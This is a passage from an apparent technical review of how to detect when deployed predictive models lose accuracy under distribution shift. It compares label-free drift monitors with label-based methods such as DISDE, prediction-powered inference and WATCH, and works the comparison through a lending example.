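The more realistic test used American census data. For each state, a model was trained on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts. An operator could take an alarm from this monitor seriously, but the absence of one would be little evidence that the model was still performing well, since the monitor missed about half of the harmful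 shifts.

In a comparison on health survey data with 8,593 new cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and the error predictor detected 74%. But 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% for the error predictor. Before any shift had begun, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 tests on batches of 1,000 cases. A test calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate should raise far fewer, so the experiment may not have reproduced the conditions Detectron's calibration depends on.

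### What each guarantee assumes about the link

The guarantees concern different things, and only some of them depend on $P(Y \mid X)$.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Assumption about $P(Y \mid X)$ after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Detectron | Sufficiently greater disagreement on target inputs means that the inputs have shifted | None |
| CALD | A limit on false alarms when the inputs have not shifted | None |
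| D3M | A limit on alarms when no well-fitting model disagrees more on the target data | None, but any connection with accuracy requires an unchanged labelling |
| Disagreement discrepancy | An upper limit on target error | The labelling is unchanged, and no worse than the critic found |
| Error predictor | A limit on false alarms about high errors | Mistaken flags do not become more common |

The first three guarantees hold however the link changes, because they concern only the inputs and the models. They would still hold after the lender's repayment scheme, even though none of these monitors could detect it.

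The limit on target error is the only guarantee in the table that would let an operator know how high the error could be, and it needs the strongest assumption. If the link is unchanged and the support condition also holds, importance weighting can in principle estimate the accuracy itself. The bound is therefore most useful for inputs that are rare or absent in the source data, where weighting fails. But for those inputs, the source data also give the least evidence that the true labelling is as simple as the critics.

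The error predictor's assumption differs in that it can still hold when the link changes. If flagged applicants become harder to predict, fewer flags are mistaken and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee protects only against false alarms, and the error predictor, like any label-free monitor, cannot detect a pure concept shift.

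## How often the link between inputs and labels changes in real data

Most of the accuracy estimates described so far are right only if the link between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, has not changed since testing. Researchers can check this assumption on past data whose labels have since arrived. They take a model that lost accuracy in a new place or a later year and work out how much of the loss came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in the link.

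### Splitting a measured loss

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this called DISDE. A model's error rates before and after a shift can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets. DISDE therefore uses a "shared" distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$Q(x) \propto \frac{P_S(x)\,P_T(x)}{P_S(x)+P_T(x)}$$

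Let $e_S(x)$ be the model's error rate on input $x$ in the source data and $e_T(x)$ its error rate on the same input in the target data. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

$$\text{err}_T-\text{err}_S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[e_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[e_S]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[e_T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e_S]}_{\text{link}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[e_T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e_T]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

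The first term is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common. The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the error rates, so it measures the effect of a change in the link between inputs and labels. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source data.

In the earlier home ownership example, the share of low-income applicants rises from 40% to 70%, and their default rate falls from 60% to 50% because more of them own homes. Accuracy falls from 78% to 62%. If the lender records only income, DISDE gives these steps:

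| Mix of applicants | Error rates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source (40% low income) | Source | 22.0% |
| Shared (56% low income) | Source | 26.8% |
| Shared (56% low income) | Target | 32.4% |
| Target (70% low income) | Target | 38.0% |

The change in the link accounts for 5.6 of the 16 points lost, or 35%. If the lender also recorded home ownership, the default rate within each group would be the same before and after, and DISDE would attribute the whole loss to the change in inputs.

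Cai and colleagues show the same effect with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and they used DISDE to attribute much of the loss to a change in the link between inputs and labels. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

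DISDE needs target labels to compute $e_T(x)$, so it can explain a loss that has already been measured but cannot replace a monitor.

The link term also differs slightly from the error that a label-free monitor would make. Importance weighting would estimate the lender's accuracy at 69%, which is 7 points too high, while the link term is only 5.6 points. They differ because the last term also uses the new error rates, so it includes some of the effect of the changed link.

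This matters most when the two datasets overlap little. Suppose students made up 0.1% of source applicants and 10% of target applicants. They would make up only about 0.2% of the shared distribution, so if they began to default more often, DISDE would count almost all of the resulting loss as a change in inputs. If the source data had no students, the whole loss on students would fall into the last term.

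### Tabular data from different places

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five tabular datasets, three from the American census and two on traffic accidents and taxi trips. The table gives the seven main examples from their collection of shifts, WhyShift. The last column gives the R² of a straight line fitted to the source and target accuracies of models from 22 algorithms. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

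| Data | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to the link | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
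| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, changes in the link between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the loss. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 80%. The paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, so it is unclear how many pairs had smaller losses. With either percentage, a monitor that assumed a fixed link would probably have missed most of the loss in most of these pairs.

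The R² values are a problem for agreement-on-the-line, which estimates accuracy from a line that many models share. The models' accuracies barely followed a line when the loss came mainly from a change in the link between inputs and labels.

Liu and colleagues selected pairs with large drops in accuracy, so these results do not show how often the link changes when accuracy holds up. Almost all the pairs also compare different places, whereas a monitor usually follows one model in one place over time. In the table's only natural shift over time, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the change in the link accounts for less than one of those points. Liu and colleagues report that, among the natural shifts they studied, changes in inputs were prominent only in shifts over time. This agrees with the census test of PAPE, where estimates that assumed a fixed link stayed accurate in the same state for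 one or two years.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) supports the finding about places with a larger study. Across 7,650 source-target pairs, changes in the link were again more common than changes in the inputs. But the study used the same three census tasks as WhyShift, so it extends the result to more pairs of places but not to new kinds of data.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN v2, a newer model, on both WhyShift and TableShift. The model handled covariate shift but lost substantial accuracy under concept shift. Better models do not remove the problem, because a model cannot learn a new link between inputs and labels from old labels.

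### Missing variables and changed outcome rates

Liu and colleagues suggest that the link changes so often in tabular data because the tables omit variables that affect the outcome. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) study hidden confounding, in which a missing variable affects both the inputs and the label. If the distribution of that variable changes, then $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can all change at once, so neither covariate shift nor label shift holds. From experiments that include real data, they conclude that hidden confounding is common in tabular benchmarks.

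One example is a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. American states have different eligibility rules, which the household data don't include, so two households in different states with the same recorded income and size can have different chances of receiving food stamps.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 prediction tasks, each with a shift between two groups. They trained many kinds of model on one group and tested them on the other. The losses for the best simple baseline varied widely:

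| Task | Groups differ in | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct in a learning programme | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant loss or gain, so the shifts in the table are not a random sample. They write that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, the labels and the link between them.

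They also found that a model's source accuracy and the change in the overall outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. This does not show which kind of shift caused the losses, because covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can all change the outcome rate. In the lender example, a covariate shift to 70% low-income applicants raises the overall default rate from 30% to 45%. Part of the relationship may also be arithmetic. If a model predicts repayment for everyone, its accuracy falls by exactly as much as the default rate rises, whatever the kind of shift.

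The finding is still useful for monitoring, because an organisation may learn the overall outcome rate before it has labels for individual cases. But accuracy can also fall while the overall rate stays the same, as an earlier example showed.

### Image recognition

People label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph usually contains the information that determines its label, whereas a table of incomes and ages leaves out some of what determines whether someone will default. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the link between inputs and labels to change less in image and language tasks than in tabular ones, unless the labels are very noisy. They did not measure this difference on images, and the 7,650 pairs in the later study are also all tabular.

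Even if the link between whole images and labels is stable, the link between a network's internal features and the labels can change, because features leave out some of the information in an image, much as a table leaves out variables. Cai and colleagues tested this with satellite images of land and buildings. The source images dated from before 2013, and the target images dated from 2016 or later and covered a different mix of world regions. They compared an ordinary network with a domain-adversarial one, which is trained to make the features of source and target images similar.

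Both networks lost accuracy, and the domain-adversarial network did no better than the ordinary one. DISDE attributed most of the ordinary network's drop to changes in the features, but most of the domain-adversarial network's drop to a changed link between features and labels. Domain-adversarial training had only reduced the visible difference between the two sets of images.

Anyone monitoring the second network's features would have seen a smaller shift but an equally serious loss. An image monitor that uses internal features therefore relies on the link between those features and the labels staying stable, which is a stronger assumption than a stable link between images and labels.

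### When a changed link also changes the inputs

Some practitioners accept that no monitor can detect a pure concept shift without labels, but argue that such shifts are rare. If the link between inputs and labels usually changes together with the inputs, an input monitor will usually raise an alarm. Whether they are right depends on what caused the change.

| What changes | Effect on inputs | Effect on the link | Example |
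|---|---|---|---|
| A cause of the inputs only | Change | None | A lender advertises in a new district with similar borrowers |
| The frequency of a label that causes the inputs | Change | Changes | A dengue outbreak brings more patients with fever |
| A hidden cause of both inputs and labels | Change | Usually changes | A recession lowers incomes and raises default rates |
| A hidden cause of the labels only | None | Changes | A repayment scheme helps borrowers without altering their applications |

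The reply works for the second and third rows, at least if the change is big enough to detect. It fails for the last row, which includes new laws, new treatments and new definitions of the label.

Even when the inputs change, the size of the change can be a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. Suppose a recession raises the low-income share of applicants from 40% to 45%. Default rates rise from 60% to 70% among low-income applicants and from 10% to 30% among high-income ones. The model's accuracy falls from 78% to 70%. But the population stability index is only about 0.01, far below the usual alarm level of 0.2, and importance weighting estimates accuracy at 76.5%. Both measures move in the right direction, but by too little to worry the lender.

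Faulty data can change both the inputs and their link to the labels at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. The service counts each customer's recent activity by joining two tables. If the join fails for some customers, it records their activity as zero. Active customers then look inactive, although they are no more likely to cancel than before. The true cancellation rate among customers with a recorded activity of zero therefore falls.

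They simulated this fault and a real decline in activity, then estimated the model's F1 score with two existing methods. Importance weighting assumes that the link between recorded inputs and labels stays fixed, while optimal transport assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but each customer's outcome has not. The table gives each method's average absolute error, on a scale where a perfect F1 score is 1.

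| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half of the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when customers' behaviour had changed, but less accurate than no weighting when the join had failed. An input monitor could raise an alarm in both cases, but engineers could not tell from it which estimate to use. They could tell from the data pipeline's logs, which would show that the join had failed. This makes a failed join easier to diagnose than most concept shifts, whose causes lie outside the organisation's systems.

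### How well input signals follow true performance

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten detectors that need no labels. It tests seven of them on eleven real data streams and excludes the other three because they were too slow or their results depended on chance.

Real data streams are difficult to use for testing drift detectors because usually nobody knows when the data changed. Researchers often retrain a model after each alarm instead and check whether its accuracy improves. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, object that this confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt. A detector that raised alarms at random could look useful because retraining on recent data tends to help.

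They instead shuffled seven real streams to remove any existing drift, then introduced changes at known times. ABCD(X), a detector that sees only the inputs, ranked first on every stream when they abruptly rearranged the features. When they relabelled one class as another without changing the inputs, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14. Its average rank was still 12.7 when they removed all cases with high values of one feature, so a detector can miss a change even when it affects the inputs. Like the label-flipping experiment on Lending Club loans, this test measures what happens after a chosen change, not how often such changes occur.

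Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, followed two models through real changes over time. The first, trained on data from January 2026, predicted from a message's text whether readers of eleven Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would forward it widely. The second, trained on data from 2019, predicted which Reddit posts about climate would get many upvotes.

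The paper describes a label-free monitor that combines three signals, but the scores in its tables are just the average of one minus the model's confidence. If the confidences were calibrated, this score would equal the error rate. The table gives the Telegram results and a separate measure of how easily a classifier could distinguish each month's messages from January's.

| Month | Change in inputs | Monitor's score | True error |
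|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| February | 0.403 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| March | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| April | 0.646 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| May | 0.572 | 0.242 | 0.346 |

The monitor's score rose by 3 percentage points while the true error rose by 21 points. From March to May, the inputs became more like January's again and the score fell slightly, but the error kept rising. On Reddit, the score rose from 0.241 in 2019 to 0.268 in 2023, while the error rose from 0.153 to 0.345.

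The January error is probably too low. As the training set grew from 300 to 4,000 messages, accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on January messages but only from 71% to 76% on February ones. This suggests some of the January test messages were also in the training set. Even without January, though, the monitor understates the loss. Between February and May, its score rose by 1 point while the error rose by almost 11 points.

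Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that the monitor ranks the periods well. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, where 1 means the same order. With only five periods, a random order would give at least 0.60 about one time in six and at least 0.90 one time in 24. Much of the Telegram correlation comes from January. They also say that the monitor anticipates error "up to six years ahead", but each score is not a forecast, because it uses inputs from the same period as the error it is compared with.

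The model's confidence was more useful for ranking individual messages. When the Telegram model was used only on the 70% of messages that the monitor rated safest, its error fell from 29% to 23%. A signal can help decide which cases to send to a person even if the error estimates based on it are far too low.

The paper does not use DISDE or any similar method, so we do not know how much of the loss came from a change in the link between inputs and labels. New topics and vocabulary could have made the confidences unreliable even if that link had stayed the same. Either way, the result would have been the same for an operator who relied on the score.

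### Medical models and false alarms

A sepsis model that the software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals performed "substantially worse" in practice than the company had claimed, according to a study by Wong and colleagues cited by Cai and colleagues. This finding is a comparison with Epic's own figures, and it does not show whether a drift monitor would have given a warning.

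The hospital tests of D3M come closer, because they compare alarms with true performance on patient records. Every monitor detected the drop in performance caused by a growing share of much older patients, but that is a large change in inputs, which favours input monitors. A new treatment that lowered the death rate among otherwise similar patients would be a harder test.

On the same hospital records, several monitors failed in the opposite way, raising more alarms than D3M in years when performance barely fell. Leest and colleagues cite two studies of practitioners in which measures of input drift correlated only weakly with actual losses. They point out that an entire group of missing columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important feature may do serious damage. The size of a change in the data does not depend on whether the model uses the affected feature.

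### Where the assumption is reasonable

The assumption that the link between inputs and labels stays fixed is best supported for images that people can label by sight under stable rules, when mainly the camera, scanner or weather changes. Even then, part of the evidence is an argument about how people create labels. A hospital should recheck the assumption whenever it changes its diagnostic guidelines. It should be more careful if its monitor uses features from a network trained to hide differences between source and target data.

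The census results also support the assumption that the link between inputs and labels stays the same, at least for survey data from the same population over a year or two. This support is limited because it comes mostly from American census questions. The Telegram model's error rose by more than 10 points in three months, so a short interval alone doesn't justify the assumption.

The link between inputs and labels may not be stable in credit scoring or in predictions from patient records, because outcomes depend on jobs, prices, treatments and policies that the data may not record. The link may hold for years and then change in a recession or after a new treatment, and good results from the stable years would not show how large the error could become. A lender or hospital can use a label-free estimate as an estimate of what the model's accuracy would be if only the inputs had changed.

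The evidence against a stable link between inputs and labels is clearest when an organisation moves a tabular model to a new state or country. In WhyShift, changes in this link accounted for most of the performance loss in the large majority of serious cases, so the organisation should expect to need labels from the new place before it relies on the model. The link also changes when a broken data pipeline alters what the recorded values mean. The organisation should then repair the data before it estimates anything.

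## What a few labels add

The lender can't detect a pure concept shift from new inputs alone, however many it collects. The repayment scheme caused such a shift, cutting the model's accuracy from 78% to 62%. If the lender picks 47 applicants at random and finds out whether they repay, it has about an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

### How many labels the lender needs

Let $A_0$ be the model's source accuracy and $A_1$ the lower accuracy that the lender wants to be able to detect. The lender labels $n$ randomly chosen target cases and raises an alarm if the model gets too few of them right. The number it needs is roughly

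$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{A_0(1-A_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{A_1(1-A_1)}}{A_0-A_1}\right)^2$$

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. The formula uses a normal approximation and assumes the source accuracy is known exactly.

| What happened | New accuracy | Labels needed | Unlabelled inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment scheme, same mix of applicants | 62% | 47 | No number is enough |
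| Low-income share rises to 70%, same default rates | 69% | 142 | About 16 reveal the new mix |

In the second row, unlabelled inputs are far more efficient than labels if the lender is right to assume that default rates have not changed. Using the 142 labels doesn't require that assumption.

With 47 labels, the lender would raise an alarm if the model got 31 or fewer right. Because the count must be a whole number, the exact power of this rule is about 76%, so a careful lender would label a few more cases. Small drops in accuracy take many more labels to detect, since halving the drop roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a fall from 78% to 76% takes about 2,700.

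An organisation may want to ignore small losses in performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the lender tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, it tests whether performance is below 73% instead of 78%, and needs about 108 labels to detect a fall to 62%. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

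Detecting a fall in performance takes fewer labels than measuring its size. With 47 labels, the 95% interval around an estimate of 62% extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points either way takes about 1,000 labels.

### Which cases get labels

The formula assumes that every target case is equally likely to get a label. A lender that sees outcomes only for the high-income applicants it accepts would still measure 90% accuracy after the scheme.

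Unequal chances are acceptable if the lender knows them. Suppose it accepts every high-income applicant and a random tenth of the low-income applicants whom its model would refuse. Out of 1,000 applicants, it gets labels for 600 with high incomes and 40 with low incomes. After the scheme, the model is right about 540 of the first group and 8 of the second. The raw accuracy is 548 out of 640, or 86%. But each low-income label stands for ten applicants, so the lender should count it ten times:

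$$\frac{540 + 10 \times 8}{1{,}000} = 62\%$$

The lender could also concentrate its labels where it suspects a change. With labels for only 11 randomly chosen low-income applicants, it could raise an alarm if the model was right about three or fewer. This test has a false-alarm rate of 3% and detects the effect of the scheme 84% of the time, but it would miss any change among high-income applicants.

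Weighting fails if the chance of getting a label depends on something nobody recorded. Medical statisticians have studied the resulting error, known as verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). The paper's example is a model that predicts acute coronary syndrome from heart recordings. Doctors decide whom to test partly from clinical information the model does not receive, so which patients have labels depends on more than the recordings.

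Selective labeling can also make a good model look bad. In simulations of clinical models, *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found that evaluating with only the observed labels lowered a model's apparent ability to separate the classes by up to 20%, perhaps enough for a hospital to abandon the model by mistake. Retraining on such labels is also risky. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts has a positive outcome, so retraining on accepted cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

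If outcomes take a year to arrive, the lender's 47 labels describe last year's applicants. The sample may also mix applicants from before and after a change. If half of them applied before the scheme began, the model's expected accuracy on the sample is 70%, and the lender needs about 178 labels instead of 47. The lender should also wait until every outcome in the sample is known, because defaults become known before full repayments do.

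### Combining labelled and unlabelled data

Prediction-powered inference uses a few labels to correct an estimate made from many unlabelled inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, adapt it to monitoring from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let $g(x)$ be any guess at the deployed model's error on input $x$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong about labelled target case $i$ and 0 if it is right. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled target cases, the estimated error is

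$$\widehat{\text{err}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_i - \eta\, g(x_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the average guess on the unlabelled inputs $\tilde{x}_j$, and the second corrects it with the labels. The number $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the target data, the two terms in $g$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor.

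Suppose the lender uses its old error rates as guesses, 40% for low incomes and 10% for high incomes. After the scheme, the true rates are 80% and 10%, for an overall error of 38%. The lender labels 100 applicants and by chance gets 50 with low incomes instead of 40. The model is wrong about 45 of them, so the labels alone give an error of 45%. The average guess is 25% in this sample but 22% among all applicants. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate becomes 0.22 + 0.45 − 0.25 = 42%. With the best value, $\eta = 2.33$, it is 38%, the true error.

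The unlabelled data corrected an unlucky mix in the sample, but the labels provided all the evidence that the error rate had risen. The variance of a single labelled outcome is 0.236, half from differences between the income groups and half from differences within them. Unlabelled incomes can remove only the variance between groups, so they can at best halve the number of labels the lender needs.

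Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In their first experiment, they gradually added noise to a classifier's images, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm. In the second experiment, a language model had to answer harder questions, and its error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The unlabelled inputs brought only modestly earlier alarms, but the method's false-alarm guarantee holds without any assumption about the kind of shift.

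Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, combine the two kinds of data differently. At each step, their test

1. fits a small model to a fresh batch of labelled cases,
2. uses it to predict labels for a batch of unlabelled inputs,
3. repeats both steps on many datasets drawn from the old distribution, and
4. computes a score that is above 1 if the new predictions contain more positives than usual.

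The test multiplies the scores together over time. If nothing has changed, each score averages 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. This holds no matter how inaccurate the fitted models are.

The test responds to any change in the joint distribution that raises the score, so interpreting an alarm requires a further assumption. If $P(X \mid Y)$ is fixed, an alarm means that the class frequencies have changed. If $P(X)$ is fixed, it means that $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. Suppose the lender assumes that $P(X)$ is fixed, but the low-income share rises to 70% while the default rate within each income group stays the same. The test would raise an alarm, and the lender would wrongly attribute it to concept shift.

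Tenzer and colleagues report that their test detects concept shift more often than several alternatives, including one based on prediction-powered inference. That gain must come from how the test uses the labels, not from the extra inputs. When $P(X)$ is fixed and known, the lender could generate such inputs itself, so they carry no information about default rates. But under label shift, new inputs do carry information about the class frequencies.

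### Reliability for every class

A check on overall accuracy can miss a class on which the model keeps failing. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study how many labeled examples it takes to rule this out. Their classifiers output a set of possible labels, which must contain the right label at least 90% of the time for each true class. The classifier scores how badly each label fits the input and includes the labels whose scores fall below the threshold for their class.

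Unlabelled target data identify the distribution of inputs, but the right thresholds depend on the distribution of scores within each true class. Han and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that a rule without target labels may therefore have to output larger sets than necessary to be reliable. In the lender's case, their construction compares two possible situations with the same mix of incomes. In the first, only low-income applicants default. In the second, some high-income applicants default too, with much higher scores. A label-free rule outputs the same sets in both. To be reliable in the second, it must often list default as a possibility for high-income applicants, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first. A rule can be perfectly reliable without any target labels if it always lists every label, but such sets are useless.

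With $K$ classes, the number of labels needed per class to learn every threshold to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\log K/\varepsilon^2$. The method also needs a minimum number of labels before it can exclude anything. For 90% reliability in every class, with 95% confidence, that minimum is 42 labels per class for the lender. For a task with 60 classes, it is 74 per class, or 4,440 in total.

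Rare classes increase the number of labels needed when the labels come from a random sample. After the scheme, only 14% of the lender's applicants default, so the lender would have to label about 300 applicants to find 42 defaulters. In a simulation with 345 classes, some ten times as common as others, Han and colleagues drew enough labels to give each class its quota on average, but the method still could not set a useful threshold for 59% of the classes.

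Their experiments also show that an average can hide failures on individual classes. When a model that recognises human actions was applied to new people, label sets built from source data contained the right label 88% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for the worst class.

A smaller labelled sample can still show roughly where a model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the sample to train a second model that predicts whether the old one is right, and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. Amoukou and colleagues' label-free alarm also uses an error predictor, but trains it on source labels. An error predictor trained on target labels can learn about a changed link. If it shows that the lender's model is right about only 20% of low-income applicants, then 80% of them repay,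 and the lender should reverse its predictions for that group.

### Monitoring as labels arrive

Labels usually arrive a few at a time, and an operator wants to look at the results as they come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make this safe with a confidence sequence, as Amoukou and colleagues do without labels. Their test compares two bounds:

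- an upper bound on the model's source error, computed once
- a lower bound on its target error, taken from the confidence sequence and updated with each label

The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance, whatever kind of shift occurs. The labels can arrive late or in batches.

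With 1,000 source cases and a simple bound, the lender's upper bound on source error would be about 26%. The true error after the scheme is 38%, so the lender needs enough labels to estimate it to within about 12 points before the alarm sounds.

When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since deployment, which responds slowly to a late change. If the lender has already collected 1,000 labels at an error rate of 22%, it needs over 330 more at 38% before the average passes 26%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. This version will eventually raise a false alarm, so it limits how often false alarms happen rather than the chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is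 shorter when the error rises more.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to identify the kind of shift. Their monitor measures how far each prediction is from the true outcome and ranks that error among the errors on earlier labelled cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence against this, called a conformal test martingale, which grows if large or small errors become more common.

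A covariate shift would also change the ranks, so a second monitor watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts applying importance weights to the earlier cases. The ranks are then still evenly spread if the link is fixed and the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues interpret the two monitors together:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
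| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The second diagnosis is doubtful, because the same two alarms also go off when both the inputs and their link to the outcome have changed. For example, a recession that lowered incomes and raised default rates at every income level could look like an extreme covariate shift. The third diagnosis is better supported, though the input monitor may have missed a change.

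The table below compares average delays under concept shift, measured in labelled cases. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, one false alarm is allowed every 20,000 cases on average.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, repeated alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
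| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast in the first comparison, but the difference mostly disappears in the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test responds only when performance gets worse, while WATCH can also respond when a change in the link makes predictions more accurate.

### Changes that a labelled monitor can miss

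A monitor that uses labels can still miss a large shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example in which the input and outcome are both numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is on average half the input. The monitor ranks each case by the true probability density of its outcome given its input, which is the ideal score for making predictions.

In the first simulation, the average input and outcome both move from 0 to 2. For any given input, the outcome is now 1 higher on average, so the monitor's winnings grow beyond $10^{255}$. In the second, the average input moves to 20 and the average outcome to 10. The outcome is still half the input on average, so every rank remains equally likely and the monitor detects nothing.

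The monitor in this example uses the label of every case, so its results don't prove that label-free monitors miss concept shift. It detected the changed link in the first simulation but missed a pure covariate shift, which any label-free test on the inputs would have caught. Missing that shift did no harm, because the predictions stayed valid and just as precise. But the example assumes that the forecaster knows the true link everywhere, and a real model fitted to inputs near 0 might have done badly at 20.

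A later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), proves more generally that a monitor of this kind cannot detect any shift that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged, which can include concept shift. The score in the example depends only on the size of each error, so the monitor would not detect a change if errors that used to be split equally between overestimates and underestimates all became underestimates of the same sizes. The lender has the same problem if it tracks only accuracy, which can stay at 78% while default rates change in both income groups. It would see those changes if it sorted the labels by income.

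### Signals that depend on the outcome

Some information about outcomes arrives before the labels do. Complaints, early missed payments and staff decisions to override a model can all depend on $Y$ as well as $X$, so the no-detection argument does not apply to them. For a signal $Z$,

$$P(Z \mid x) = \sum_y P(Z \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

If $P(Z \mid x,y)$ stays the same, a change in how often the signal $Z$ occurs for a given kind of input $x$ means that the link between $x$ and the label $y$ has changed.

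Suppose half of eventual defaulters miss a payment in their first three months, compared with 5% of those who eventually repay. Before the scheme, 32% of low-income borrowers miss an early payment. When their default rate falls to 20%, the share missing an early payment falls to 14%. The lender could detect this change with about 35 low-income borrowers, after three months instead of a year.

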